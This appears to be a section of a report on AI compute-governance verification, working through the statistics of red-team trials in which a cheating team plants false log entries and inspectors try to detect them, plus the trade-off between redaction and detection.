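### What a small trial can support

If the inspectors find all 20 planted entries, their true detection rate may still be well below 100 percent. Let d be the chance of detecting one false entry. The chance of detecting all 20 is d^20, if each is an independent test. When d is 0.86, this is about 5 percent, so an inspector who usually misses one false entry in seven could get a perfect score by luck. The lowest rate that 20 successes out of 20 support at 95 percent confidence is

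0.05^(1/20) = 0.861

or about 86 percent. The table gives the equivalent figure for other results.

| Planted entries | Found | Detection rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | At least 55% |
| 10 | 10 | At least 74% |
| 20 | 18 | At least 72% |
| 20 | 19 | At least 78% |
| 20 | 20 | At least 86% |
| 59 | 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | 299 | At least 99% |

The 86 percent in the first row is an average over the mixture of violations the cheating team plants. If the team plants five examples each of omitted work, false labels, understated jobs and missing machines, a perfect score supports a detection rate of only 55 percent for each kind. A real operator who cheated would choose the kind that inspectors find hardest to detect.

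The same calculation applies to laboratory results. Kimpson detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, which would support a detection rate of at least 98.4 percent on the GPU he tested if the episodes were independent. He had one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is compatible with an underlying rate of about one every two hours.

Planted entries in the same job aren't independent, so a trial with 59 entries spread over several facilities would be much more informative than one with 59 entries in a single job. The result also depends on the cheating team's skill. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a public contest could attack verification methods, and different teams would probably invent different tricks.

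The operator's auditors could judge the same cells using the full log to measure how much redaction weakens the inspection. Suppose the auditors find five planted entries that the inspectors miss, and the inspectors find none that the auditors miss. If redaction made no difference and the two teams were equally skilled, the chance that all five differences would favor the auditors would be 1 in 32. A difference of one or two entries could easily be luck.

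A better score on one measure may mean a worse score on another. As War on the Rocks argues, each extra assurance can expose valuable information, and attempts to limit the exposure leave more uncertainty. If disclosing exact submission times let the inspectors find two more planted entries but also let the privacy team identify five more customers, the operator and the inspectors would have to decide whether the change was worthwhile. They should repeat the trial after any change to the redaction table, using new planted entries because the inspectors will have learned from the old ones.
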